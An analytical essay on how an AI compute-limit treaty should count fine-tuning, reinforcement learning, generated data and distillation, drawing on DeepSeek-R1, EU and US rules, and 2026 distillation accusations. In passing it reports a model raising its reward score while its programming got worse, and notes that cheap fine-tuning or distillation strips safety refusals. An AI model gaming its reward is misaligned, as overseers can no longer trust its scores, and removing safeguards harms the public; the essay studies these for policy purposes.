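In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15% of the original training compute. Counting every later run would give regulators too many models to track. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already listed over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% because a scaling law predicts that 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, about the smallest improvement they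 could reliably distinguish from noise.

That test works for disguised pretraining but not for reinforcement learning. A 15% rule would not have counted the run that turned V3's base model into R1, because that run used about a twentieth as much compute as pretraining. A treaty would be safer if it counted all later training and let inspectors approve small jobs quickly.

### Which runs belong together

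A cumulative rule needs a test for deciding when separate runs count as one. MIRI's draft forbids states from splitting up chips or moving them between sites to escape monitoring, but has no matching rule for training runs.

The clearest test for counting two runs together is whether they share parameters. If a run starts from parameters that an earlier run produced, the computation for both should count, however long the company paused between them. If engineers average the parameters of several models, the computation behind each of those models should count. Inspectors could check a company's account against saved copies of the model, which the draft lets them request for monitored runs.

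The definition should also cover model expansion, in which engineers copy a small trained model into part of a larger one and continue training. Adding together the computation from both runs doesn't account for how much the small model saves. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, training the small model took 1% of the total computation, but starting from it roughly halved what the large model needed. They suggest lowering the threshold whenever a developer uses the technique. Published savings range from 20% to 76%, so the lower threshold would depend on which study the negotiators relied on, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure the savings.

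Shared data is too broad a test for linking training runs, because almost every developer trains on the same public web pages. A narrower test would link two runs when one model is trained on the other's output. Whether to count all of the older model's training compute toward the new model's total is a separate decision.

The broadest test is whether computation served a shared purpose. Casper and colleagues would count all the computation a developer uses to produce the finished system, and would treat organisations in a formal partnership as one developer. If a company trained five specialist models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and used software to send each question to the right one, this test would add the five runs together, whereas a parameter test would treat them as five legal runs. But two laboratories that cooperated without a written agreement could still avoid having their computation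 combined, and a large company would have to prove that its translation model and its coding model were different projects.

For a ban, the main test should be shared parameters, because inspectors can check for them without judging anyone's intentions. Purpose is more useful as a reason for inspectors to refuse consent when a company proposes several similar runs just below the limit.

### Failed runs, searches and generated data

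Suppose the company's first attempt at Alder went wrong after 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the engineers started again from random parameters. Casper and colleagues would count the failed attempt. Engineers learn from failures, and if failed runs didn't count, a company could call any inconvenient run a failure. But none of that computation went into the finished model. The company also can't know in advance how many attempts will fail, so inspectors couldn't tell it beforehand whether the project would be legal. It makes more sense for a treaty to require a report of every failed run, but to count one towards the ban only if the company reuses its parameters or its output.

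Developers also train many small models to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far to move the parameters at each step. MIRI's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so the whole search seems to count as one run. For example, 200 trial models of 4 × 10^21 FLOP would each fall below the Monitored Threshold, but the search would total 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft doesn't define "large-scale", and inspectors would need a number.

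The gap is bigger for generated training data. MIRI's definition presumably counts the computation a model uses to write attempts during reinforcement learning, because that writing is part of the process that changes its parameters. But a company could have the model write the attempts first and fine-tune it on the successful ones later. The writing would then be a separate process that changes no parameters, so it presumably wouldn't count, even though the company would have done much the same work for much the same result.

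If each of the university group's ten million worked solutions was 10,000 tokens long, and the permitted model was the size of R1, writing them took 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Adding the 9 × 10^21 FLOP that the group spent on training brings the total to 1.6 × 10^22, which would be enough to require approval.

Counting the computation behind generated data can also lead to double counting. According to Casper and colleagues, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on output from R1, so V3's widely quoted budget left out the cost of R1. But DeepSeek also built R1 on V3's base model, so a careless count of the computation behind V3 would include V3's pretraining twice. The rule should say that each run is counted only once in a total.

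A company that buys data generated by someone else's model may not know how much computation went into it. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating this from the price, and setting a separate limit on cost that applies whether or not a project reaches the compute limit. Generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while data written by people is expensive and takes none, so a developer can stay under either limit alone by switching from one kind of data to the other.

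They would exempt open data and models that a developer gets for free, since anyone can already use them. To stop a company from publishing a half-trained model and then resuming training with the count reset to zero, they suggest that regulators still count anything the company released within about six months before the project began. That may be enough for a domestic reporting law, but under a treaty, a state could have one laboratory publish the half-trained model and another finish it. The exemption should therefore cover only models published before the treaty, and those models should have their own allowance for further training.

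Casper and colleagues would also leave out work done only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the exclusion to an auditor. A ban gives developers a much stronger reason to label ordinary training as safety work. Since refusal training is usually a small part of the total computation, a treaty could count it without discouraging much of it.

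### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but the numbers less exact. MIRI's draft counts the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. It doesn't specify how to do the conversion for training, but its formula for chip capacity weights operations by their number of bits. If the same weighting applies to training, an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit operation, and a 32-bit operation counts as two.

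Alder's 9 × 10^23 operations would therefore count as 9 × 10^23 in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and as 1.8 × 10^24 in 32-bit. Using fewer than 16 bits doesn't lower the count, which is sensible because DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic without an obvious loss of quality. If the rule only weighted operations by bits, a company could legally perform 2 × 10^24 of them in 8-bit or 4 × 10^24 in 4-bit. Doubling the count for 32-bit training is harder to justify, but few developers would choose to train a large model that way.

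Precision also affects how quickly a hidden cluster could break the rules. In 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s running at full speed would perform 9.6 × 10^21 operations in a week, slightly less than the Monitored Threshold. Scher and colleagues say reaching it would take "around one week", but that is realistic only in 8-bit arithmetic, at about half of peak speed. Chips that could train in 4-bit arithmetic might halve the time again, even if the cluster still counted as 16 H100-equivalents.

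### What current laws count

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The vetoed SB 1047 was narrower. As Pistillo and Villalobos read that bill, fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already above 10^26, so a developer could have taken a model just below the threshold and fine-tuned it past 10^26 without the fine-tuning compute being counted.

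SB 53 doesn't mention failed runs or generated data. Its duties apply to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the definition. It isn't clear whether a company that slightly modifies someone else's 10^26-operation model has used the computation in the original. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does.

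New York changed its counting rule in 2026. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the old definition with California's wording and drops the cost test. Dropping the test will matter more as computation gets cheaper, because the old definition would not have covered a model above 10^26 operations if its compute cost less than $100 million. The amended law also exempts academic research at accredited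 colleges and universities in the state.

The EU's AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. An explanatory passage in the Act counts computation used to generate data, fine-tune the model and otherwise improve it before deployment. For a distilled or compressed version, the Commission's guidelines also count the original model's computation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The main change in 2026 was in enforcement, with the guidelines giving 2 August as the date when the Commission could start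 imposing fines.

| Rule | Threshold | Later training | Generated data | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP per run | Separate limit of 10^23 per run | Only if part of the training process | Actual or 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, cumulative | Added | Not mentioned | Integer and floating-point, no conversion |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Added | Added | Floating-point |

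The Act's reference to floating-point operations leaves a small gap because, read literally, it would not cover a model trained with integer operations, which the American laws count. None of these rules counts the computation from users running a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same omission in the revoked American executive order and in the UK's emerging code of practice.

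### One model under three rules

Here is Alder's full history, counted against a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The company generated its examples with an older model of its own.

| Work | FLOP | Per run | Shared parameters | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for settings | 5 × 10^22 | Counted alone | Left out | Added |
| Abandoned first attempt | 2 × 10^23 | Counted alone | Left out | Added |
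| Pretraining | 9 × 10^23 | Counted alone | Added | Added |
| Generating examples | 1 × 10^23 | Left out | Left out | Added |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 8 × 10^22 | Counted alone | Added | Added |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 4 × 10^22 | Counted alone | Added | Added |
| **Figure compared with the limit** | | **9 × 10^23: legal** | **1.02 × 10^24: illegal** | **1.37 × 10^24: illegal** |

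The company can finish under MIRI's per-run rule, with inspectors' consent. Both rounds of reinforcement learning are also below the separate limit for post-training. If the treaty adds up runs that share parameters, the company has to stop halfway through the second round. A whole-project count would stop it about 25 days into the 30-day pretraining run, because the search and the abandoned attempt have already used a quarter of the allowance. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule would make Alder legal again, because the two later rounds together use 13% as much computation as pretraining.

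The best count for a ban would add up the computation for all runs that share parameters, including the computation the company used to generate data for them. Alder's total would then be 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP. The company could have stayed within the law by planning a smaller pretraining run with a margin for error. Raising the assumed utilisation from 35% to 40% increases the hardware-based estimate by about 14%, so inspectors should refuse a plan that comes within a few per cent of the limit.

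## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on existing models

If a treaty banned only new pretraining runs above 10^24 FLOP, a company could still take an existing model trained with more compute than that and train it further. The company would keep everything the model had already learned and need compute only for the improvement. The pool of such models, many of them public, has presumably grown since Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 in mid-2025, because no rule has stopped developers from training more. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it.

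MIRI's draft treaty sets a Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP and counts any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. A company continuing V3's pretraining on new text could therefore use only a tenth of the compute allowed for a new model. Scher and colleagues reason that governments can't stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, but can stop them from making large modifications.

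The draft describes pretraining as the run that first optimises a model's parameters, so a developer could copy a pre-treaty model's parameters into part of a larger network, call the result a new model and claim the full 10^24 limit. To prevent this, the lower limit should apply to any run that starts from pre-treaty parameters.

### Which side of the line DeepSeek-R1 falls on

DeepSeek's engineers did almost exactly what the Post-training Threshold is supposed to restrict when they turned V3's base model into R1. They first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The engineers then went back to the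 base model and produced R1 by alternating fine-tuning with two stages of reinforcement learning. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the time each part took on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

The conversion to FLOP depends on utilisation. At the 33% that V3's pretraining achieved, each chip does about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts utilisation at 23%, but measured against the higher peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, so the working speed is nearly the same. The last column of the table shows the results for much lower utilisation.

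| Work | H800 chip-hours | FLOP at 33% utilisation | FLOP at 5% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 5.9 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^20 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 4.8 × 10^22 | 7.3 × 10^21 |
| Total | 147,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^22 |

R1-Zero's training run exceeds the limit by about a fifth if its chips ran at 33% utilization, but it is legal if utilization was below 28%. Reinforcement learning usually has lower utilization than pretraining because the model writes its attempts one token at a time, and short attempts may have to wait for long ones to finish.

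Guo and colleagues give enough detail to count the operations instead. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. Epoch AI reads an average length of about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's graphs, but attempts got longer near the end, so this calculation uses a generous 10,000. With two operations per active parameter to write each token and six to train on it, the total is 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

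This count leaves out some overheads, but even doubling it would keep the run well below the limit. Attempts would have had to average about 63,000 tokens for the run to reach 10^23 by the same formula, and DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 for most of the run.

The low count does imply that the chips ran at under 5% of their peak speed, which Epoch AI had thought unrealistic. Epoch AI's estimate was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost forty times higher. It had to guess the number of attempts per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this was the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. It used 65,536, but Guo and colleagues later reported 512. The draft entitles inspectors to the training code, so they shouldn't have to guess this number.

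If the official figure is the operation count, R1-Zero was legal, subject to inspectors' consent, and a run six times as large would also be within the limit. The start-up that planned to use 8 × 10^22 FLOP for reinforcement learning would use about five times as much compute as R1-Zero did.

Fine-tuning on examples takes even less compute. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each. Training a model of V3's size on them for two or three passes takes 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the Monitored Threshold.

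### What the training added

During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The finished R1's improvement over the chat version of V3 varied widely from test to test.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36% | 66% |
| Rank among human contestants (Codeforces) | 59th percentile | 96th percentile |
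| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59% | 72% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42% | 49% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 25% | 30% |

The biggest gains came on contest problems, where a computer can quickly check an answer. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took too long. For tasks such as writing, which have no simple check, they used a second model to score the attempts. The model in training could learn to earn higher scores without getting better at the task. In one experiment its reward kept rising while its programming got worse, so they used this kind of scoring only for the last 400 steps.

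This may slow the start-up. To find out whether a proposed AI experiment is any good, it has to run the experiment, which could take far more computation than writing the proposal. If the experiment is to train a small model, a developer could argue that the training is a separate run. The treaty should count computation spent on scoring attempts towards the run that uses the scores.

### How gains grow with compute

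Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how results improve with more reinforcement learning. In their main experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The improvement followed an S-shaped curve:

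gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the model's starting score, A is the highest score it can approach with that training method, and C is the computation spent. C_mid is the computation that produces half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's recommended method, B was about 2. With that value, a third of C_mid produces 10% of the possible gain and three times C_mid produces 90%.

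So most of the improvement comes within a ninefold range of compute, and the effect of a fixed limit depends on where that range lies. A limit of 10^23 FLOP blocks nine-tenths of the gain if it is a third of a model's C_mid, but only a tenth if it is three times C_mid. A base model that has had little reinforcement learning, like V3, can still gain a lot from a modest run, whereas a model near the top of its curve gains little from more of the same training.

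Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. Inspectors could use the same method to forecast an approved run's performance and stop it early, but the forecast would apply only to problems like those in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such predictions varied with the training data and the subject tested.

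Developers can also raise the highest score that training can reach. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts raised it too. MIRI expects the draft's list of approved techniques to include algorithms that existed before the treaty, which would presumably include DeepSeek's method. Inspectors would have to decide whether a change such as more precise arithmetic counts as a new technique.

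A better starting model makes an even bigger difference. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The same allowance of 10^23 FLOP therefore produces a more capable model when the base model is stronger.

Companies have increased this kind of training quickly. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and report that OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. Companies seldom publish the share of training compute that goes to post-training, so it is hard to know whether that share has risen above the 10 to 20% that observers estimated in mid-2025.

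People disagree about how much more can be gained by scaling up reinforcement learning. Sceptics point out that it started as a tiny part of the budget, so companies could increase it by moving chips from other work. Once it rivals pretraining, another tenfold increase requires a much bigger total budget. After OpenAI released GPT-5, some expected only one more tenfold increase before reaching that point. Others reply that the next thousandfold increase should help at least as much as the last one, because it will teach models to work productively for longer on harder tasks. The sceptics' argument concerns budgets far above 10^23 FLOP. Even if they are right, anyone with a good base model and a way to check answers can get the early gains, which take little compute and are the ones a treaty has to address.

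### New abilities or old ones drawn out

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only draws out existing abilities, the base model limits what a developer can achieve, and a ban on large pretraining runs would prevent most frontier development. If it creates new ones, developers could keep improving old models for as long as they could find suitable problems to train them on.

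Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt, but about the same number when each gets many.

When Cheng and colleagues trained open models from Alibaba and Google, they most often found, particularly in maths, that the trained models did better on one attempt but solved fewer problems than the base models within 1,024 attempts. In another experiment, the average number of different strategies that Alibaba's model used per question fell from 3.2 before training to 2.7 after. Guo and colleagues also credit the base model, writing that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

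But Cheng and colleagues found the opposite on a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved. Training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Khatri and colleagues say that the ProRL project, which trained a small model for 16,000 chip-hours, uncovered strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

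None of this proves the strategies were new. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a model could never produce a particular strategy, and even 1,024 attempts can miss a very rare one. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts just by using its rare strategies more often.

The evidence favours the view that training draws out abilities the model already has, at least for runs of this size, but this can still make the model much more useful. An ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless someone can recognise the right answer. Reliability also matters in long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one job in 200. At 99%, it finishes about three in five. A treaty should treat such an improvement in reliability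 as a gain in capability, even if the model learned nothing new.

Inspectors would also find it hard to predict a run's side effects. Cheng and colleagues trained the two companies' models on the same maths problems, and on many other subjects one company's model improved while the other's got worse. Approving a run because it contains only maths would therefore be risky unless inspectors also tested the finished model on other subjects.

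### A fixed limit or a share of the original

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute only has to document its own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission set the threshold high so that most businesses could adapt models without extra paperwork. Its guidelines aren't legally binding.

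As a ban, the same rule would be very lax for large models. The table compares it with MIRI's fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP.

| Original training compute | Allowance under a one-third rule | MIRI's limit as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | 100% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10% |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP (V3) | 10^24 | 3.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 0.1% |

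The two rules give the same allowance for a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the one-third rule is looser for models trained with more. It would allow about sixty runs the size of R1-Zero on V3, and about 2,000 on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The one-third rule would therefore give the largest allowances to the models most useful to a violator.

MIRI's fixed limit allows fewer attempts as models grow, because each attempt takes more compute. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens. With ten times as many active parameters, it is enough for 3.4 million. That is still most of the 5.3 million that DeepSeek used, and a stronger model may learn more from each attempt.

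A fixed limit also doesn't require inspectors to know a model's history. Under the EU guidelines, a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a substitute threshold. Freshfields, a law firm, gives this as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The threshold for an undocumented model therefore differs a hundredfold depending on how regulators classify it.

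Repeated modifications weaken both rules. Suppose nine companies modify V3 in turn, each starting from the previous company's version and adding 30% to the compute. If the rule measures each modification against the previous version, each company stays below the one-third threshold, but total compute grows more than tenfold, to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the rule always measures against the original V3, the total still reaches 3.7 times V3's compute. Under MIRI's limit, nine runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would add only 27% to V3's compute. Together, though, they would use 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, about eight times what the draft allows in a single run, and the treaty would permit this unless it keeps a running total across successive versions of a model.

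The EU rule has another exemption that a treaty shouldn't copy. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the rule binds only downstream companies. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life. This exemption makes sense when the developer already has duties under the Act, but under a treaty it would let DeepSeek retrain V3 without limit while restricting everyone else.

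The fixed limit is clearly better for a ban, but it is less clear whether 10^23 FLOP is the right number. If negotiators want to prevent another jump like the one from V3 to R1, that limit is too high, because it is six times R1-Zero's operation count. They could lower the ban to about 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring now begins, but that would also stop a lot of ordinary work. The alternative is to rely on inspectors to refuse consent. Under the draft's article on training, inspectors must check the techniques against the approved list, but the article doesn't set an expected gain above which they should refuse. It needs to, because the start-up's techniques could all be on the list.

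### Weights that are already public

Governments cannot use a treaty to recall a model that thousands of people have copied. They could order hosting sites to delete the strongest models, which would inconvenience casual users, but a state or a serious company would have kept its own copy.

The draft's compute limits also can't preserve the safety training in existing public models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning could compromise the protections in a public model like R1. Fine-tuning V3 on 800,000 examples takes less than 10^22 FLOP, so a much smaller run to remove refusals would fall below every limit in the draft. Lowering the limits enough to cover such runs would put hobbyists under inspection, and the runs would be very hard to find anyway.

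A treaty can restrict the larger training runs that turn a public base model into a much more capable one, and the limit on unmonitored chips helps with this. At DeepSeek's pace, 16 chips would need almost nine months to repeat R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours, and fitting a model with 671 billion parameters in their memory during training would be difficult. Smaller base models would be easier to train in secret, but they start out weaker.

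Governments can also keep the stock of public models from growing. Under MIRI's draft, any model that exists when the treaty takes effect can receive further training. A company that saw the ban coming would have good reason to finish its largest pretraining run first, and to publish the result if it wanted others to build on it. Negotiators could remove much of that incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off, such as the day talks begin. Models above 10^24 FLOP created after that date would get no allowance for further training, and parties would agree not to publish their parameters.

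## Distilling a permitted model into a new one

Even if a model's parameters are secret, anyone who can send it questions can distil it by training another model on its answers. If a treaty lets a sanctioned project serve its model to the public, other developers can distil that model, and doing so may take so little computation that they never have to declare the training run.

### How a student learns

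The original form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In ordinary pretraining, the student finds out only which token came next. In distillation, the training program adjusts the student to match the teacher's whole list. After the words "the patient has a", the teacher might give "fever" 30%, "cough" 20% and "piano" almost nothing, so one example teaches the student about many possible continuations. The program measures the mismatch at each position as

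mismatch = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The mismatch is zero when the two lists agree. To calculate it, a developer needs the teacher's parameters or a service that returns the full list. Companies that sell access to their models usually return a few of the highest probabilities or none.

A developer with only a customer account can fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers. The answers are more useful if they include the reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers, so companies have started to hide the trace.

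In the third form, the student generates its own answers and the teacher corrects them. This helps because a student trained only on the teacher's text isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, the correction can cover every token the student wrote. A developer with an ordinary account can still ask the teacher to grade each answer, but needs access throughout training. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers for reinforcement learning in this way.

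All three take little computation because someone else has already done the search for solutions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at problems, with little more than a right-or-wrong mark on each to learn from. A student model trains on finished solutions and gets a correction at every token. It is also often smaller than its teacher, so each token takes less computation.

### What students gain

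DeepSeek's preprint on R1 gives the best-known results. The company fine-tuned six open models on the 800,000 sample answers, and a student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, against about 80% for R1. Reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, without a teacher, reached only 47% after more than 10,000 steps.

Fine-tuning that student took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's Monitored Threshold. But the base model was Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the design formula, that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's pretraining. Producing a strong model therefore took far more than 2 × 10^21 FLOP in total, because DeepSeek transferred R1's way of reasoning to a model that was already pretrained.

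Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, needed far fewer examples. From 59,000 questions, they chose 1,000 difficult and varied ones and collected reasoning traces for them from one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, or 57% when they forced it to keep working longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53%, which is only one more correct answer on the 30-problem contest, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 37%. A thousand examples can't contain much new mathematics, which suggests that most of the ability was already in the base model.

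In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Apple researchers Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied distillation on full probabilities, using models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its training data and its teacher's loss. Distillation beat ordinary pretraining if the teacher already existed or would teach several students. If a developer had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary pretraining was the better use of computation. With enough data and computation, ordinary pretraining always caught up with distillation. A treaty would put most developers in the situation that favors distillation, because strong teachers would already exist and large pretraining runs would be illegal.

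### Where students fall short

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, compared students trained on reasoning traces with students trained on plain answers. A single teacher, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and then off, so the two sets of examples differed in nothing else. The researchers trained students of five sizes and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The largest student had 14 billion parameters, and these are its average scores after training on 1.3 million general examples:

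| Tests | Trained on plain answers | Trained on reasoning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 66 | 74 | 84 |
| General, multiple choice | 82 | 90 | 95 |
| Maths, open-ended | 54 | 75 | 92 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 76 | 91 | 95 |

Even the better student scored well below its teacher on open-ended questions, which had no answer choices. The two middle columns also roughly show how much a company protects by hiding its model's reasoning. Without that reasoning, a student of this size scores about 8 points lower on general tests and 15 to 21 points lower on maths, but it still learns a good deal from the answers alone.

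Reasoning traces are five to twenty times longer than plain answers, so training on them takes more compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared student models trained with equal compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually matched or beat a smaller one trained on reasoning traces. On general multiple-choice tests, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers needed a fifth of the compute of a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces to reach similar accuracy. Traces were worth the extra compute mainly on open-ended tasks, for students with at least 7 billion parameters. A developer working under a tight compute limit might therefore choose plain answers, in which case hiding the traces would make little difference.

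Small students lost ability outside the subject they trained on. After training on 300,000 maths examples, the smallest student, with half a billion parameters, scored 32 on general open-ended tests when the examples were plain answers and 8 when they contained reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 71 and 69 respectively. On general multiple-choice tests, maths reasoning helped the larger student, which scored 90, as high as the one trained on general examples.

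In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the training examples contain little about either. This matters for any rule that allows distillation in harmless subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, but the finding fits the pattern in the larger students. The company adds that the frontier model's safeguards don't carry over to the student.

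### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers who spread the requests over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting exchanges, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google made similar accusations the same month, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

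The numbers soon grew. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. The September report accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
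| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These are totals of requests, not all of which became training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research. Some developers obtained Claude's answers to other people's requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own models' work, and extracted Claude's reasoning for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had logged the conversations of people using Claude through intermediaries.

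Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures come from its own logs, but American security agencies support the general accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory is less convincing on DeepSeek. It calls the quoted $5.6 million cost of V3 misleading because the figure leaves out distilled data, and it lists a dozen American models whose output it says DeepSeek used for V3 and R1. Most of those models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Their output could only have been used to train later versions, which the $5.6 million never covered.

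Better independent evidence comes from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It reports that Chinese organisations are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, and notes that distillation is not illegal.

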